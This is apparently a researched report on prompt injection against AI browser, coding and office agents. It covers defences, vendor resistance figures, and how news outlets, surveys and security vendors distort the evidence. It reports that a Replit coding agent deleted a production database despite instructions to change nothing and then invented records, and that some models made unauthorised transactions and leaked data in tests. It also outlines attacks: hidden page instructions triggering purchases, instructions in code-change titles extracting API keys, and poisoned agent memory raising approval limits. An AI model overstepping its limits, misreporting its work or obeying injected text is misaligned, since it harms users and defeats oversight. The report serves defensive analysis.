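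Most of the products asked for confirmation before taking a risky step, but this didn't help much. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click something on the page without saying what it would click or why. In one demonstration, the click placed an order when the user had only asked for a summary of reviews. The coding assistants did explain their reasoning, but it looked sensible because it was based on the false fact. Even a careful user could have approved these actions, because the requests left out the detail that would have revealed the attack. A request that showed the product and its price would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

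One defence tracked where every piece of data came from and stopped all the attacks, but agents using it completed only about a third of their ordinary tasks. Labelling data with random tags that an attacker can't guess kept agents useful and cut the attacks' success rate from about 49% to 29%. The false click failed against the Atlas browser because it already used unpredictable labels. The attacks are demonstrations with no known criminal use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have confirmed that the attacks are valid, but Woohyuk Choi, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News that his team had not heard of any fix.

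Protections can also act too late. When Salt Labs attacked Manus, the agent warned its user only after running the researchers' code. A late warning may help with the clean-up but doesn't prevent the attack. Manus caught the first attempt, but it had already begun to carry out the hidden instruction, and a safety mechanism stopped it only because the action looked dangerous. TechRadar reports that Salt Labs concluded companies need to control what an agent does with its tools as well as inspect the text it reads.

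Some evidence suggests that telling a model when to ask for approval prevents harm. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on this, and tested models with and without it in realistic office software. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks stayed at about 4.4%. These tests used ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so they measure an agent's own mistakes more than its resistance to attackers. A deceived agent may be less likely to ask for approval when it should.

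### Who has gained since early 2025

In early 2025, Li and colleagues succeeded in ten out of ten attempts using handwritten posts and a fake website. Users of the newest models are much better protected against blunt injected instructions than users of that agent were. Much of the improvement seems recent, judging by the makers' own figures. The 78.6% that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6, from a February 2026 system card, would match an attacker succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios. By July, an attacker with the same number of attempts could succeed in only one of 14 against Opus 5. If Anthropic used the same 14 scenarios both times, most of the improvement happened in those five months.

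Filters have also improved separately from models. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it tested the model as a browser agent against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded. The browser extension's original safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and the new ones reduced it to 1.4%. For the older Sonnet 4, the new safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%, so a developer can protect users of an older model without retraining it.

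Coding agents and browser agents with every safeguard switched on seem to have improved the most. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have improved too, but are still more vulnerable when they run on cheaper models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when operating a computer through its screen. Companies often choose cheap models for repetitive work such as sorting incoming messages, which also exposes an agent to many strangers.

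Older models can be far more vulnerable to attacks than a maker's latest results suggest. Opus 4.8 was only one version behind Opus 5, but without safeguards, more than eight times as many of the attacks in the browser test succeeded against it. A business that still runs its agent on an older model gains nothing from the newer model's training.

People who run an agent program on their own computers get whatever resistance the maker trained into the model they connect it to, but they may lack the filters, confirmation requests and spending limits of a commercial product. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, always runs with at least the probes, so the rates for a model alone describe a home-made agent better than they describe Cowork. If the owner chose a small model, even those rates may be too optimistic, since small models were the most likely to obey the instructions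 that Khodayari and colleagues found on real web pages.

Users who approve every request lose most of the benefit of confirmation, whichever model they use. Letting a browser agent act without asking removes confirmation altogether, as Claude for Chrome's "Act without asking" mode did when Manifold examined it. Such users depend entirely on training, filters and limits. Because they won't read another warning, a spending cap or a separate account with no access to the main mailbox protects them better.

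## How incentives shape what is reported

Few people who choose an agent read system cards or web scans. Most rely on news articles, newsletters and security companies' reports, whose writers decide which part of a mixed finding to emphasise. Readers can therefore end up more alarmed or more reassured than the evidence justifies.

### One scan, several stories

Google's April post about its scan of the public web could support either view. Google described mostly pranks and experiments, but warned that the threat "is maturing and will soon grow in both scale and complexity".

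A note published under the name of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, cited Google's post and claimed that prompt injection had "crossed the line from proof-of-concept to live exploitation". The note was unofficial and written with help from AI. Its claim is partly right, since the instructions were on real websites rather than in a laboratory. But "exploitation" normally means that an attacker has used a weakness against somebody, and Google had reported no victims. The note therefore presents planted payloads as confirmed compromises.

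The threat-information service OffSeq made the opposite mistake. Its *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* advises that "no urgent remediation is required" because the attacks are unsophisticated and not widespread. It does suggest limiting the untrusted data an AI system sees, but not urgently. However, Google's scan did not cover email, and Google expected attacks to increase. A company whose agent reads strangers' messages and can send replies would be unwise to wait.

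OffSeq lists as its source another summary, SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. The SecurityWeek article is the fairest of these accounts, and its headline gives both halves of Google's finding. But it describes instructions to collect credentials and email them to an attacker without mentioning that Google's published example of attempted data theft was a website author's experiment.

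The description of the 32% figure changed as people repeated it. Google reported a relative increase of 32% in its "malicious category" between two scans of the archive. SecurityWeek called this an increase in malicious prompt injection attempts. The newsletter *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) ran the headline "32% surge in prompt injection attacks", although its summary kept the word "malicious" and gave the dates. Google had counted texts on web pages, whether or not any agent ever read them, and most of the texts it found were outside the malicious category. Someone who saw only the headline could easily think that a third more agents had been attacked.

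### What the surveys asked

Surveys of companies produce much larger numbers. Sista AI, which sells help with AI governance, cites a 2026 survey of 750 senior technology leaders in the UK and the US. Of these, 54% said their organisation had experienced or suspected a security or data-privacy incident involving an AI agent in the past year. That includes 34.9% who said an incident had definitely happened and about 19% who only suspected one. Sista AI doesn't say who ran the survey or who paid for it, so readers can't tell whether the sponsor sells a remedy.

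"Incident" also covers far more than attacks. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) recounts how a coding assistant at Replit deleted a production database in 2025, despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and then invented thousands of records. No attacker was involved, but a survey respondent could truthfully count this as an incident, or a case in which an employee gave an agent a confidential file. Sista AI nevertheless uses the 54% to answer how often prompt injection happens to real companies, and it also drops the words "data-privacy" by the end of its article.

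Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to businesses, got a lower figure when it asked a narrower question. In its survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, 32% said they had faced a prompt-based attack on an AI application. This figure is more relevant to the dispute, but it could include people typing hostile text straight into a chatbot, and it doesn't show how many attacks did any harm.

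At the other extreme, BusinessWorld's *99% of firms report attacks targeting AI apps, services* (2026) covers a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks of more than 2,800 security executives and practitioners. Almost all reported at least one attack on their AI applications and services, and the company's report urged them to adopt an "agentic-first" solution. Because nearly everyone answered yes, readers can't use the result to tell companies with a serious problem from those that have seen one failed attempt.

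Surveys can also understate the number of attacks, because a security chief who can't detect hijacked agents may honestly report none.

A small survey can look more solid when people repeat its result without the sample size. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a vendor of software for controlling agents, cites a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, 34.7% of whom said their organisation had dedicated defences against prompt injection. The margin of error is about nine percentage points. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* repeats the percentage without the sample size and concludes that most companies' AI systems are exposed. But a company without dedicated defences may still be well protected if its agents can't send data out or their maker's safeguards are good.

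### The 340% rise

The most widely repeated number may not come from a real count. Kelly reports that the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, documented a rise of about 340% in prompt injection attempts in a year. The CIS report exists, but the figure does not appear in the summary in CIS's *Prompt Injections* (2026), in the CIS press release, or in Help Net Security's detailed account of the report, *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

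According to Kelly, CIS supposedly took the 340% figure from "industry threat intelligence" from late 2025. The security vendor Polygraf repeats the figure in *Prompt Injection Attacks* and also credits unnamed threat intelligence from that quarter. Neither gives a count for either of the two years being compared, and the figure has no traceable primary source.

Other publications give the number different origins. Daily AI Bites' *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (2026) credits CIS, but changes "attempts" to "attacks". AstraBastion's *State of AI Security 2026* presents a 340% increase as a finding from its own analysis of more than 10,000 incidents. By June the AI company OrcaRouter had included the figure in a report, and ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* repeated it from syndicated news. These may all be repetitions of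 one unsupported claim, though a reader who found the number in five places might take them as confirmation.

The figure may come from a statistic about payments to researchers. HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay researchers for reporting flaws, recorded $2.1 million in payments for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, up 339%, according to SonnyLabs. The similarity between the two figures could be a coincidence, and there is no evidence that anyone confused them.

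Kelly also attributes to CIS a finding that 67% of successful attacks went undetected for more than 72 hours. At best, this figure covers only attacks that someone eventually detected, so even a careful version of it would not show how many attacks succeed.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) became more emphatic as it publicised its report. On its 18 March page, it described prompt injection as "likely an increasing threat" to state and local governments and wrote that attackers were already testing it. In its 1 April press release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), it announced real-world examples in which attackers had used prompt injection to steal data. Help Net Security describes several of the report's examples as proofs of concept. They include the Morris II worm, which researchers built, and the Amazon Q intrusion, in which the malicious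 code never ran. The press release ends with a contact for CIS's penetration-testing services.

### Who gains from each account

Security companies have an obvious reason to stress the danger. OrcaRouter's *AI Agents Are Getting Socially Engineered, Says AI Threat Report 2026* (2026) announces a threat report and a free firewall in the same headline. Vectra AI puts the market for protecting prompts at $1.98 billion in 2025 and expects it to reach $5.87 billion by 2029, growth that depends on companies believing they need the products.

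Vendors can make research look like crime. One vendor, Polygraf, lists five "confirmed" enterprise incidents dated to 2025 and 2026, but researchers carried out or discovered all five, and one dates from August 2024. The list includes EchoLeak, which has no known victims, and a forged passport image that a researcher presented at a conference.

A company's evidence can be accurate even if the company sells protection. Wiz sells cloud security, yet it reported that AI agents contributed little to the Nx theft. According to ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks*, the security company CrowdStrike found criminals hiding prompts in a phishing email to confuse the AI that sorts incoming mail. But CrowdStrike cautioned that such techniques had not yet shown "consistent effectiveness at scale".

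The key points in ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025* omit that caution. The article cites CrowdStrike and claims that attacks affected over 90 organisations and caused significant financial losses. Those organisations might include cases like Nx, where attackers had already broken in before they prompted the victims' own agents. Without knowing what CrowdStrike counted, a reader can't assume that outsiders' text hijacked an agent at each organisation.

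A researcher's successful hijacking of an AI agent can lead to a conference talk, a paper or a bounty, while a week of failed attempts usually leads to nothing. Valid reports of prompt injection on HackerOne's platform rose by 540% in a year. In *HackerOne*, an article for the website Expert Insights, Witts (2025) uses the rise as evidence that attacks on AI systems in use are "surging". But the reports came from researchers looking for flaws, and rising rewards would encourage more of them to look. The increase is good evidence that products contain many such flaws, but not that criminals are using them.

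The companies that run agents benefit when people think attacks fail. They choose which tests to publish, and they can often decide whether a reported weakness counts as a vulnerability. But they also publish unflattering results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in OpenAI's message-board test.

### When companies decline a report

In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan found he could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Daily AI Bites reports that he got agents to reveal API keys and other secrets by putting instructions in the titles and comments of code changes and bug reports, which outsiders can often write. GitHub at first dismissed his report about its Copilot agent, then paid him $500 in March 2026. Anthropic paid $100 and updated its documentation, and Google paid an undisclosed amount.

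None of the three published an advisory or gave the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier in the public register of software flaws. Daily AI Bites is an anonymous site that also repeats the 340% figure, so its details deserve some caution. If those details are right, the flaws were serious enough to earn rewards but would not appear in statistics based on that register.

Companies don't classify these flaws consistently. EchoLeak received a CVE number, as did a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an attacker change its settings so that it stopped asking for approval. The Copilot flaw that Guan reported did not receive one. According to Daily AI Bites, one argument against registering these flaws is that prompt injection is an emergent behaviour of the model rather than a fault in the code, and that any remedy is only partial. Thacker similarly holds that injection itself isn't the vulnerability,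 but wants companies to fix whatever lets the data out, and they can document that fix like any other.

Bounty rules often require researchers to show a specific effect and to be the first to report the flaw. These conditions are reasonable, since a company shouldn't pay twice for one discovery, and text that makes a chatbot say something odd may not threaten anyone. But they can also hide a flaw that hasn't been fixed, as when Anthropic closed Manifold's report as a duplicate, or when Perplexity at first saw no security impact in CometJacking. A declined report is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

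### Why victims may stay unknown

Some victims may never learn that they were attacked. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that current security tools can't detect or record the instructions sent to an AI model, so an attack may trigger no alert and leave no log entry. Kelly points out that even a complete record of the agent's actions may not reveal the attack, because a hijacked agent's actions can look authorised. Investigators would also need the text the agent had read, which may have disappeared from the page by then. Both warnings come from people with something to sell, but the argument doesn't depend on their commercial interest.

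Other victims will notice a loss but attribute it to something else. Someone whose agent bought the $3 software licence would see a small charge from an unfamiliar seller. If they complained at all, their bank would probably treat the charge as ordinary card fraud.

A company can also settle privately with a customer who lost money, on condition that neither side talks about it. Nobody knows how often this happens, and secrecy also makes it easy to circulate stories that can't be checked. Daily AI Bites attributes to Zenity an account of attackers who altered the memory of purchasing agents. In this account, the agents then treated their approval limit as $500,000 instead of $10,000 and approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. Kelly mentions an assistant that reportedly sent out an entire client database after reading a vendor's invoice. Neither account names the company. The purchasing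 fraud would be about 25 times as large as the first Bankr theft, so confirming it would matter a great deal. Nobody has done so, which could be because of a confidential settlement or because somebody retold a hypothetical example as fact.

Legal duties to report cover only some cases. Help Net Security lists four deadlines:

- four hours for major incidents under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms
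- 24 hours for an early warning under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors
- 72 hours for incidents involving frontier models under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027
- 15 days under California's SB 53, which also concerns frontier models.

These laws don't create a general duty to disclose that someone hijacked an agent. A small shop or a private user may not have to report anything under any of them, and a report to a regulator may not become public.

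Public bodies helped build the Gray Swan competition benchmark for testing agents, but there is no similar independent count of harm. OWASP publishes regular lists of incidents, including one that OWASP (2025) compiled from online sources and direct reports, covering both attacks and research. OWASP (2026) describes its list for the first months of this year as "not designed to be an exhaustive report". For April to June, OWASP selected six cases, again combining incidents with technical disclosures.

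Such a list can't show whether attacks are becoming more common, because its editors choose the cases. Daily AI Bites' *CATASTROPHE* nevertheless used the early 2026 list to claim that AI attacks were "exploding", and called the list's entries breaches.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that the low number of known cases understates the risk because security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. The number may understate the risk to a company that stops defending itself. But a blocked attack doesn't harm anyone, and if OWASP is right, some cases are missing because the attacks never succeeded.
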